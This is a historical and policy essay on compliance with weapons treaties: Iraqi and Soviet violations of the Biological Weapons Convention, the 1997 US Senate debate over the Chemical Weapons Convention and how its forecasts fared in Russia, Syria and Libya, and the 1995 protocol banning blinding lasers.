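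Iraq's secret violation came after it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, when it denied ever having made germ weapons and passed off its main factory, Al Hakam, as an animal-feed plant. UN inspectors exposed the lie by counting imports, which showed that Iraq had bought tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making the agents, and that August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law had defected, it disclosed the weapons. This took the inspectors four years, even with powers of entry that no ordinary treaty grants. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence erred in the other direction, reporting an active germ programme that searchers later failed to find.

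Meanwhile, other governments were trying to add verification measures to the convention. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft ran to about 200 pages and would have required states to declare their biodefence laboratories and other sensitive sites, accept occasional visits, and submit to an investigation if another party made a serious charge. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the text even with changes. He argued that visits to declared sites would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

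Past cheating had become an argument that both sides could use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Biological Weapons Convention Protocol*, the record of a hearing on the draft, opens with Representative Christopher Shays recalling the Soviet arsenal and the efforts of Saddam Hussein. Supporters of the protocol could cite this history to show why a treaty without inspectors was not enough, while opponents could reply that countries willing to lie on that scale would also lie to them.

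Experience gives some support to both views. When American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts lied and steered them away from equipment. A technician at Vektor nonetheless told one visitor about work with smallpox, and the team left convinced that the programme was offensive. A visit can therefore produce valuable evidence even if the hosts obstruct it. But the visitors knew where to look because Pasechnik had defected, and the protocol would not have provided inspectors with such a source.

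The fear that inspections would expose secrets also had some basis. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercial parts and copied a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. The government called this work defensive, but American officials would surely have called the same projects in Russia a violation. Coe and Vaynman's general account of why states refuse inspections fits the episode well.

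Supporters have not revived the protocol. Dando and Whitby (2024) quote the president of the 2022 review conference, who called compliance and verification "the issue at the heart of the previous deadlock" and hoped that a new working group could take them up. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that the group was drafting text in 2025, but procedural disputes kept it from adopting a final report. The convention had 190 parties by then. The United States, which had rejected the protocol, was inviting other countries to join an initiative to monitor compliance with the help of AI. The group met again in August 2026 with compliance and verification still on its list of topics, according to CBW Events (2026).

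### The American verdict on other states

The convention has no inspectorate, so the most widely quoted judgements about compliance come from one party, the United States. American law requires the president to report to Congress each year on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The latest edition, which the State Department published in 2025 as *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, covers 2024 and leaves chemical weapons to a companion report. The department writes it with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence and after consulting the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. In the report, a "violation" means the government has determined that a state broke its obligations, and a "compliance concern" means the facts or the law remain uncertain.

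| Country | Party since | American finding | Main grounds in the public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1975, as the Soviet Union | Violation: has an offensive programme | It absorbed the Soviet programme, never accounted for it fully, and is renovating a military virus institute at Sergiyev Posad |
| North Korea | 1987 | Violation: has an offensive programme | It can produce agents and probably deliver them, and has filed no declaration since 1990 |
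| Iran | 1973 | Concern | Military-linked institutes do toxin research that could serve either purpose |
| China | 1984 | Concern | Military institutes study toxins, and it has never disclosed a programme dating from the 1950s |

The department assesses that China kept an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s. If so, China was in breach for several years after joining the convention, which is a stronger conclusion than the department's own finding. The department concedes that it does not know whether Iran's leadership has ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

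Outsiders can't check much of this. A weapons programme would need renovated institutes, but a country worried about epidemics might renovate them too. Any stronger evidence is in secret annexes. Washington is also judging its rivals, and it found itself in full compliance. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) describes Moscow's record as worsening and improving with the general level of tension. Washington's readiness to accuse may well have varied with tension too.

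Sceptics of arms control have complained too. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand a more thorough one. Coverage has also varied. According to the 2025 edition, the reports have addressed Iran every year since 1993, yet the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) found that the biological chapter of the 2018 edition covered only Russia. Classified versions may explain the discrepancy.

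The accused governments deny the charges or make accusations of their own. Iran has declared that it has no biodefence programme, only "some defensive studies". North Korea's only declaration, in 1990, contained nothing relevant. After the 2020 edition, a Chinese spokesman accused the United States of "fabricating" issues and posing as a judge, according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World’s Deadliest Weapons*. Chinese officials then missed a video meeting about the convention, citing technical problems, according to The Washington Times (2021).

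Russia has responded by accusing Ukraine and the United States. In 2022 it became the first country to file a formal complaint with the Security Council under the convention. Only China voted with it for an investigation. Moscow renewed its accusations after June 2026, when the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries (RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*). A Russian general pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories studying plague, anthrax and Ebola (Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026)). In October a Foreign Ministry official said that Ukraine had been developing components of biological weapons with Pentagon support and might still be doing so (RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026)).

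The evidence does not support the accusation. Public health laboratories study plague and anthrax because people and animals catch them, and the convention allows that work. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, treats Gabbard's presentation of the material as misinformation. But the exchange shows that the convention offers few means of settling such a dispute. Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov has himself called for a mechanism under the convention to examine relevant research, according to Sputnik's *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026).

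### What the cheating bought

No one has shown that the Soviet Union ever used its biological weapons in war, and the secret programme's best-documented victims were Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade on their history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), but could not establish a clear plan for using the weapons in war. The weapons could not deter or intimidate anyone, because Moscow denied having them. The Soviet government also already had enough nuclear warheads to destroy any enemy.

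If a major war had come in the 1980s, this assessment might look naive. Western hospitals were not prepared for antibiotic-resistant plague, and smallpox vaccination had stopped almost everywhere. The Soviet case is reassuring largely because nobody used the weapons in war.

American biological weapons could have protected the United States from Soviet ones only by threatening retaliation, which nuclear weapons already did. Vaccines, detectors and drugs were the useful protection, and the convention permits all of them. Wallop's complaint about neglected defences has some force. In the Gulf War, the United States had enough anthrax vaccine for only about 150,000 of its nearly 700,000 troops. The belief that germ warfare was over may have contributed to that shortage, though the treaty did not cause it.

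The objection that the treaty made cheating more attractive is harder to answer, because a secret programme gives a greater advantage when the other side has stopped its own. The Soviet programme did expand greatly after 1972. But it was already more than forty years old by then, and the Americans had disarmed before the treaty, so refusing to sign would not have brought their weapons back.

The earlier formula includes only two players, so with cheating certain, the convention's value under it is zero at best. Any gain had to come from other countries, as Iklé told the Senate. Most countries with the laboratories to make germ weapons have apparently not made them, as he hoped. How many ever wanted to is hard to know, since their generals would have seen the same reasons that led Nixon to give up the weapons.

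## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1997 Senate debate

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Geneva Protocol let countries keep the gas they promised not to use. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to fix both problems. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The US Senate voted on it five days earlier, after a debate in which opponents named the countries they expected to stay out or cheat. Almost thirty years have passed, long enough to check most of what they said.

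### What the Convention requires

A party to the convention may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and it must destroy any it has, along with the plants that made them. The ban covers all toxic chemicals and their ingredients, unless the owner holds them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or testing gas masks, and in amounts that fit that purpose. A secret new nerve agent is therefore illegal as soon as someone makes it as a weapon. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare.

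Each party declares its weapons and weapons plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It also declares civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. The lists, called schedules, run from nerve agents with almost no civilian use (Schedule 1) to chemicals that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). Phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, is on Schedule 3 because manufacturers need it for plastics.

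In routine inspections, OPCW staff check these declarations on site and watch weapons being destroyed. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host may still cover equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter to protect unrelated secrets, but a guilty host can use this "managed access" to hide a violation.

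If a member breaks the rules, the others can suspend its rights, recommend joint penalties or take the case to the UN Security Council. The Convention also restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries that have not joined.

### Two days in April

Ronald Reagan's administration proposed a draft treaty in 1984, and President George Bush signed the finished treaty in 1993. The Senate was about to vote on it in September 1996 but postponed it after what Senator Claiborne Pell called "a barrage of criticism", according to the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996).

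By then the United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons under a 1985 law. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico said the treaty differed from others he had considered because it "does not ask us to give up any military capability" that the country had not already decided to give up (Congressional Record (1997)). The United States would also keep its protective equipment and its right to retaliate with other weapons. L in the earlier formula was therefore small whatever Iran or Russia did, so opponents had to show that the treaty would achieve nothing or would itself do harm.

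Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opened the debate on 23 April by saying that the treaty was not global, could not be verified and would not work. According to the Congressional Record, he also said that Russia was already violating the treaty, before it took effect, by developing agents designed to evade it.

Jon Kyl of Arizona argued the case more carefully. In his speech in the Congressional Record, he listed nine countries, out of 14 suspected of having chemical weapons, that he said had not signed: Libya, Iraq, Syria, North Korea, Egypt, Sudan, Serbia, South Korea and Taiwan. "They are not going to bind themselves to it," he said. He also predicted that states intending to cheat "will either cheat or not join at all". That prediction is hard to get wrong, but the list of names is a real forecast. (It contained one error, since South Korea had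 signed in 1993. It ratified within a week of his speech.)

Bob Smith of New Hampshire also doubted countries that had signed. He thought India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were unlikely to ratify the treaty or even comply with it, although India had ratified it the previous September. In the Congressional Record, he asked whether anybody really believed that Iran would be "a responsible party". Eagle Forum (1997), a conservative campaign group, had gone further two weeks earlier. It said that Iran, Syria, North Korea and Libya would not sign the treaty and would not be bound by it if they did, although Iran had already signed four years before.

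Opponents' best evidence concerned Russia. It had declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent, but newspapers had reported a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that it might have as many as 75,000. Its declarations also left out binary weapons, which mix two less dangerous chemicals into a nerve agent on the way to the target. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, had revealed that Russia had developed a family of such agents, called Novichok, whose ingredients could pass for farm chemicals. Kyl described the Novichok agents to the Senate by name.

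Helms could also point to General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who had helped negotiate the Convention for Moscow. Russian authorities accused him of delivering 1,800 pounds of military chemicals to buyers in the Middle East in 1993 and trying to sell them another five tons the next year. Later reports said the destination was Syria.

James Inhofe of Oklahoma concluded that it hardly mattered whether Russia ratified, since it had ratified other arms treaties and broken them. American intelligence agencies were more cautious, and two of their estimates proved more accurate than most of the speeches. In a 1995 estimate, a declassified passage of which appears in the Congressional Record for 24 April, they could not rule out that President Yeltsin would support a covert programme once the treaty was in force. In 1993 they had warned that a determined country could use delays and managed access to hide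 "a small, secret program" from challenge inspectors.

Smith thought Iraq had already shown how little inspectors could achieve. More than 1,000 of them had searched the country for five years, with more access than the Convention would give, and they were still uncovering new evidence. If they could not measure Iraq's programme, he asked, how would anyone check dozens of countries? The question was fair in 1997, but the inspectors had got rid of much more than they could prove. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no usable Iraqi stockpile, only scattered old shells.

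### Worse than nothing?

Kyl and Helms both said the treaty would leave the country worse off than no treaty would. Kyl's first reason resembled the complaint of the Chemical Warfare Service in 1926. He said the Clinton administration, counting on the treaty, had tried to cut $850 million from defences against chemical attack, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had since accepted another $1.5 billion in cuts over five years. Kyl also expected American governments to ignore violations to avoid disrupting other dealings with the violator. He thought an inspection that found nothing would be even worse, because it would in effect clear the country inspected.

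The other reason was Articles X and XI. Article X provides for assistance to a party facing chemical attack, and Article XI encourages peaceful trade in chemicals between parties. Dick Cheney, a former secretary of defense, wrote that the two articles were "a formula for greatly accelerating the proliferation of chemical warfare capabilities". Helms feared that Russia or China would build a chemical plant in Iran and claim that the treaty required it. At the time, 30 countries coordinated their export controls on weapons ingredients through an informal body called the Australia Group, and opponents expected those controls to collapse.

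The Senate had already accepted 28 conditions that addressed some of these worries. They preserved the Australia Group's controls, required search warrants for involuntary inspections of American businesses, and committed the government to maintaining its chemical defences. Five more conditions remained in dispute.

| Condition | What the United States would have had to do |
|---|---|
| 29 | Wait until Russia had ratified, honoured two earlier agreements with Washington and given up its chemical weapons activities |
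| 30 | Wait until China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran, Iraq and other states suspected of having programmes or sponsoring terrorism had ratified |
| 31 | Bar inspectors from states such as Iran and Cuba |
| 32 | Wait until the parties had deleted Article X and amended Article XI |
| 33 | Wait until the president could certify a high-confidence ability to detect one tonne of illegal agent within a year |

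Rod Grams of Minnesota said that he would support the treaty with all 33 conditions and reconsider if the Senate removed the last five. He thought it made sense to wait for Russia because the Senate had approved START II, a treaty on nuclear missiles, more than 15 months earlier, and Russia had still not ratified it. He asked in the Congressional Record "what makes us think" that Russia would follow the American example this time.

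Most supporters did not claim that every country would comply. Jack Reed of Rhode Island said it was "safe to say that some who sign the treaty will cheat", and that no treaty could persuade every rogue state to sign. He relied on the trade restrictions, which he thought would soon leave non-members short of industrial chemicals. General Colin Powell, quoted in the same part of the Congressional Record, said that refusing to join because rogue states stayed out was like refusing to join NATO because Russia was not a member.

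Carl Levin of Michigan and Richard Lugar of Indiana argued that condition 29 would leave the decision to the Russian parliament. Russian legislators had told Lugar in Moscow the previous October that the treaty was in Russia's interest and that their main difficulty was money. Opponents were using Mirzayanov's revelations, but Levin quoted a letter in which Mirzayanov called American ratification "crucial to securing action on the treaty in Moscow".

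Supporters distinguished between verifying small programmes and large ones. Secretary of Defense William Cohen had conceded that small quantities would be extremely hard to find, but he thought inspectors had a much better chance of detecting production and stockpiling on a scale that mattered in war. In a letter in the Record, the administration also answered the point about Novichok, saying that the general ban covered new agents whether or not they were on a schedule and that the parties could add them to the schedules later.

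The Senate removed all five conditions and approved the treaty that night by 74 to 26, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reports. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, voted yes because he thought the country "marginally better off with it than without it", though he doubted that the treaty was verifiable or enforceable enough. That morning President Clinton had written to him, promising to withdraw from the treaty, after consulting the Senate, if other countries used Articles X and XI to spread chemical weapons.

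### What the named states did

| State | Forecast in 1997 | Joined | Declared stocks destroyed | Later violations, and who found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Unlikely to ratify, or to comply if it did | November 1997 | Declared no stockpile | Incomplete declarations, including chemical shells sent to Libya in the 1980s (United States, 2018); no OPCW finding |
| Iraq | Would stay out | January 2009 | Remnants in two bunkers, finished 2018 | None found against the government since it joined |
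| Libya | Would stay out | January 2004 | About 26 tonnes of mustard agent by 2014; last ingredients by January 2018 | Hidden mustard agent and shells (disclosed by the new Libyan government in 2011, confirmed by the OPCW) |
| North Korea | Would stay out | Never | None | Not bound by the treaty |
| Russia | Might not ratify, and would cheat if it did | November 1997 | 39,967 tonnes by September 2017 | Novichok poisonings (Britain, Germany and others); chemical agents in Ukraine (United States, Netherlands, Germany) |
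| Syria | Would stay out | September 2013 | About 1,300 tonnes by January 2016 | Repeated use and hidden stocks (UN and OPCW investigators) |

The forecasts that countries would not join were mostly wrong. Six of Kyl's nine countries eventually joined: South Korea, Sudan, Serbia (as part of Yugoslavia), Libya, Iraq and Syria. North Korea and Egypt have not joined, and Taiwan cannot join because the United Nations does not treat it as a state.

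But the treaty's supporters can't take all the credit. Libya joined as part of a bargain to end its isolation, Iraq after an invasion removed its government, and Syria under threat of American air strikes. Reed's trade restrictions did little to hurry any of them. The Convention did provide a ready-made procedure for disarming these countries once they had agreed to disarm under other pressures.

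Iran and Russia ratified within two days of each other in November 1997, about six months after the United States. In its declaration on joining, Iran called chemical weapons inhuman (Iran Watch, *Iran's Statement Upon Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention (Excerpts)*, 1997). Nobody can prove that the American vote caused either decision, but the timing fits Mirzayanov's advice much better than Grams's analogy with START II, and better than Helms's suspicion that Moscow was preparing a way out.

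Smith's question about Iran's compliance still has no firm answer. The US government says Iran has never declared everything it should, and suspects it of researching drugs that could incapacitate people. Iran rejects the charges, and the OPCW has not endorsed them. Iraqi gas killed thousands of Iranians, which may give Iran's government unusual reasons both to hate chemical weapons and to want them.

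North Korea, the one state in the table that stayed out of the convention, probably has thousands of tonnes of chemical agent. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the North Korean leader's half-brother, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died within the hour. The American and South Korean governments blamed North Korea. Condition 30 would have kept the United States out of the treaty until North Korea ratified it, so the United States would still be out today.

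### The stockpiles

Kyl had asked how the treaty would make other countries get rid of their weapons. Eight countries, including India, South Korea and Albania, declared a combined 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under OPCW inspection. Hardly anyone in Washington had been worrying about Albania's stockpile of about 16 tonnes.

General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1997, had called the destruction of Russia's 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons the treaty's most significant advantage. Russia finished destroying them in September 2017. Smith had predicted that American taxpayers would get a bill for the destruction, which he called blackmail. He was partly right, because the United States put about $1 billion into a Russian destruction plant, though Russia paid most of the total cost. No evidence has since emerged of the additional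 35,000 tonnes that some American analysts suspected Russia had.

The United States was the last country to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons. The Public Papers of the Presidents (1997) show that the Senate replaced a domestic deadline of December 2004 with the treaty's deadline of April 2007. The OPCW extended that to April 2012, the latest date the treaty allows, and both Russia and the United States missed it. Workers at a depot in Kentucky destroyed the last American weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. Local opposition to burning the weapons caused much of the delay, and the Senate had told the president, in one of its 28 conditions, to explore alternatives. The United States had worried most about other countries' compliance, yet it openly breached the timetable. The breach did little harm because inspectors could see the weapons and nobody thought the United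 States meant to keep them.

### Russia and Novichok

On 4 March 2018, a Novichok agent left the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia critically ill in Salisbury, England, less than six months after the OPCW had certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to them, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed what the poison was, and British police charged three Russian military intelligence officers. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack. In August 2020, another Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility in both cases.

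Kyl and Helms said that Russia had these agents, would not declare them and would keep them after ratifying. All three claims now look correct. The 2017 certificate was accurate, but it covered only what Russia had declared.

The administration's 1997 answer also held up. Nobody could claim that Novichok was legal, and in 2019 the parties added two families of these agents to Schedule 1. The listing did not prevent the attack on Navalny, who was poisoned with a chemical closely related to the listed ones.

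Russia seems to have kept the means to carry out assassinations, which take only grams of agent. The 1993 intelligence estimate had warned of a small, secret programme. The 40,000-tonne stockpile was the greater danger to an army facing Russia, but a small amount of agent was still enough to kill Sturgess.

Russia's conduct in Ukraine is closer to chemical warfare in the ordinary sense. In May 2024 the US State Department determined that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and tear gas as a method of warfare. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that the practice was widespread. Russian troops reportedly use the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and into the open, where artillery and drones can kill them. OPCW laboratories have found the tear gas CS in samples from the front. The organisation has not said who used it, because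 Ukraine asked only for help identifying the substance. Russia denies using banned agents and accuses Ukraine of using them.

The penalties have been light. Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats after Salisbury and imposed sanctions on people and institutes connected with the programme. In November 2023 the OPCW's members did not re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, where it had held a seat since the beginning. Russia has still not admitted anything or opened the laboratories concerned.

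### Syria

Syria had stayed out of the Convention for 16 years when rockets filled with sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, killing hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. President Bashar al-Assad's government had broken the Geneva Protocol but not the Convention. With American air strikes apparently days away, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Convention and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of agent and ingredients. By June 2014 foreign ships had carried the declared chemicals out of the country despite its civil war, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea.

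Assad then cheated much as the sceptics had described. From 2014 his helicopters dropped barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. Chlorine has ordinary uses, so Syria could legally keep it, but using it as a weapon breaks the treaty. His government had also held back part of its sarin programme. In April 2017 an aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing about 90 people.

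Some American officials had played down the risk, as Dodge says democratic governments do. In July 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry, who had defended the Convention in the 1997 debate, said that the deal had removed all of Syria's chemical weapons. By then the OPCW was asking about gaps in Syria's declaration and investigating reports of chlorine attacks.

The Convention helped expose the cheating. Inspectors had sampled Syria's declared ingredients before destroying them, which gave UN and OPCW investigators the samples they needed to compare with the sarin from Khan Shaykhun. They found the same chemical markers in both and concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

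Punishing Syria was harder. Kyl had told the Senate that a serious case would end up at the Security Council, where Russia and China had vetoes, and it did. In February 2017 both countries vetoed sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons, and that November Russia vetoed renewing the investigators' mandate. The United States struck a Syrian airbase with missiles after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck again with Britain and France after a chlorine attack killed 43 people at Douma in April 2018. Neither the Convention nor the Council had authorized these strikes.

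In June 2018 the parties partly got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including Douma. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a small penalty for killing people with nerve gas but one they had never imposed before.

The 2013 agreement may have rescued Assad by calling off the air strikes. But strikes aimed at punishing him would probably not have destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and bombing the stores could have spread the contents. Jihadist groups were also overrunning Syrian army bases at the time. The Convention reduced the danger to the people being bombed, though it came nowhere near ending it. None of the attacks after Syria joined killed nearly as many people as Ghouta had, and most used chlorine, which is much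 less deadly than sarin.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited OPCW inspectors in. The OPCW has had to consider more than 100 sites that may have been involved in the old programme. Its members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, and in August its inspectors verified the destruction of bombs that Assad's government had never declared.

### The inspections nobody asked for

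Challenge inspections took up much of the 1997 debate. Supporters called them the treaty's strongest tool, while opponents called them useless or a licence for foreign spies. No country requested one in the Convention's first 25 years, including Britain after the Salisbury poisoning. A search of Russian laboratories for a few grams of agent might well have found nothing, which would have given Russia the acquittal that Kyl warned about. Governments that suspected violations have preferred to ask questions privately, use their own intelligence and request laboratory help. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some countries from large programmes, though there is no good way to measure this.

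Most of the OPCW's successes came from routinely checking declarations and watching weapons being destroyed. These methods can miss hidden stockpiles, as they did in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the convention in 2004, declared some of its mustard agent and hid the rest. Inspectors visited for seven years without finding the hidden agent, and learned of it only when the government that replaced Gaddafi's told them. What Syria was still hiding also began to emerge after a change of government.

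Events since 1997 have not borne out the prediction about Articles X and XI. The Australia Group still coordinates export controls, with more members than it had then, and no later American president has invoked Clinton's promise to withdraw. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, Donald Rumsfeld, another former defence secretary, had told the Senate that he would support a convention that was verifiable and global and that would eliminate chemical weapons "in the hands of the nations most likely to use them". The treaty fails by that standard, because Syria and Russia used chemical weapons after joining. But Rumsfeld's standard compares the treaty with a world free of chemical weapons, which the Senate had no way to choose. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, the United States would still have destroyed its own chemical weapons, but American inspectors would have had no right to watch Russia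 destroy its stockpile.

With the declared stockpiles gone, the OPCW's work has shifted towards suspected use and hidden programmes, where governments cooperate less and each case takes longer. It has a budget shortfall, while there are still sites to search in Syria and Ukraine continues to report gas attacks.

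## Blinding laser weapons and the 1995 ban

In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, governments banned the use of lasers built to blind people permanently. No army had yet fielded these weapons in any number, whereas armies had stockpiled gas and germ weapons for years before governments banned their possession. Scharre and Lamberth write that the laser ban has worked "remarkably well to date", and campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite it as a model.

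Lasers are dangerous to the eye because the cornea and lens focus visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, concentrating it about 100,000 times. The beam burns that spot, and a very short pulse can also burst blood vessels and fill the eye with blood. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), written to promote a ban, says no treatment can reverse the damage. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more of the beam. Goggles help only if their makers know which wavelength the enemy will use.

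Armies already relied on lasers at the same wavelengths as blinding weapons, both in rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, and in designators, which mark it for guided weapons. In one experiment, a rangefinder destroyed the eyes of animals up to 850 metres away. Any ban therefore had to distinguish blinding weapons from equipment that could blind by accident.

### Two weapons near production

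Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identified ten American programmes. The one closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 42-pound device mounted on an M-16 rifle. The Army said the LCMS was meant to find and jam enemy optics, such as gun sights and night-vision equipment. But Army lawyers acknowledged in 1994 that, within 1,000 metres, it might permanently blind a soldier looking through binoculars. The Army wanted about 2,500 LCMS units. It had also sent two prototypes of a larger laser, Stingray, to the Gulf War, but troops did not use them.

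The Chinese company Norinco was more candid when it marketed its ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at arms fairs in early 1995. In its leaflet, the company said one of the weapon's major uses was to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. It claimed the laser could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and the eye of someone using a seven-power telescope at up to five. The weapon weighed about 73 pounds with its tripod.

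### What the American military objected to

In September 1988 the Army's chief lawyer, Major General Hugh Overholt, signed a legal opinion that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers was lawful. The text appears in *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which was by then studying these weapons. The law of war forbids weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. Overholt compared lasers with shell fragments, bullets and mines, which also blind people and frequently kill them, and concluded that a laser injury was more humane. He also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because under a ban a soldier aiming a laser at a tank could lawfully blind the men riding on it, but could not aim the same laser at a man walking ten metres away.

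American senators had said much the same about gas in 1926. In the laser debate, Human Rights Watch replied that the weapons would make killing easier, because a blinded soldier would probably come under ordinary fire next. This dispute was about whether blinding is worse than other wounds, not whether an adversary would comply with a ban.

By 1995 American diplomats were relying on a more practical objection. In January the State Department's Michael Matheson told other delegations that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate lasers "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* by Arkin (1995), who was also a consultant to Human Rights Watch. In February President Clinton wrote to members of Congress that a ban could expose soldiers to war crimes charges over accidental injuries, and that negotiating it would take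 time from the more urgent problem of landmines.

The forecast that others would build such lasers anyway appears mostly in documents about what weapons to buy. In a 1987 report, the Pentagon said Soviet forces could soon deploy battlefield lasers. The Marine Corps cited the threat of enemy lasers when it asked for its own, and Overholt noted that his office had considered threat briefings. In 1994 Brigadier General Jack Nix told a conference of laser specialists that the threat "will not go away".

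Wayne Grant, an Army laser specialist, came closest to using foreign laser development as an argument against restraint. In a 1997 letter in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Dont hinder development of laser countermeasures*, he wrote that several countries were developing lasers to use against optics and that the United States could be "an owner or a victim". But he was defending devices that the new ban permitted, and he noted that his government supported the ban.

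These officials expected the weapon to spread, but none of them predicted that a country would join a ban and then cheat. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch, which campaigned against the weapon, also expected it to spread. They warned that portable blinding lasers would soon reach guerrillas and terrorists, and treated this as a reason to act before armies bought the lasers.

### The CCW and the American reversal

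The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, consists of a framework and separate protocols. The framework covers matters such as joining and amending the treaty, while each protocol sets rules for one kind of weapon. The first three dealt with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States choose which protocols to accept, and a new one enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to it. Members decide by consensus, so a single determined government can block a new protocol.

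*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an account of the talks by an ICRC lawyer who took part in them. Sweden got lasers onto the agenda of a conference that other governments had called to deal with landmines. In August 1994, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke on lasers favoured a ban, including Russia and Iran. By January 1995, 25 countries favoured one, and only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. The American government was then resisting a ban that its main Cold War rival had endorsed, although Russia's support does not prove that it would have complied.

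Human Rights Watch published its list of programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in July. The Pentagon began reviewing its policy, but on 31 August the Army still awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first fifty LCMS weapons. The next day Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and said he supported negotiations to ban them. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

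Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had chosen his words to protect the LCMS, and the text could be read that way. But on 5 October his deputy ordered the Army to stop the programme. The Army did so "reluctantly", according to the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995).

Nobody in Vienna had been sure what China would do. Its delegate announced on 26 September that China was ready to negotiate, and a few days later he asked for stricter language. Germany had proposed banning orders to blind people, and China objected that this would let off a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative. The conference adopted Protocol IV by consensus on 13 October.

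### What Protocol IV bans

A party may not use a laser weapon specifically designed to blind people permanently, whether they see with the naked eye or through glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The ICRC pressed for that wording because the French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively". A party also may not transfer such a weapon to anyone, and it must take feasible precautions, such as training its troops, to avoid blinding people with its other lasers.

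The Protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to visual acuity below 20/200 measured with both eyes. A person at that limit sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200 feet. The literal wording may not cover a weapon designed to blind only one eye.

The Protocol leaves a good deal alone:

- Dazzlers, which overwhelm a person's sight for a short time, remain legal.
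- Accidental blinding by a rangefinder or another legitimate laser is not a violation.
- Parties may use lasers against optical equipment, even if this incidentally blinds someone.

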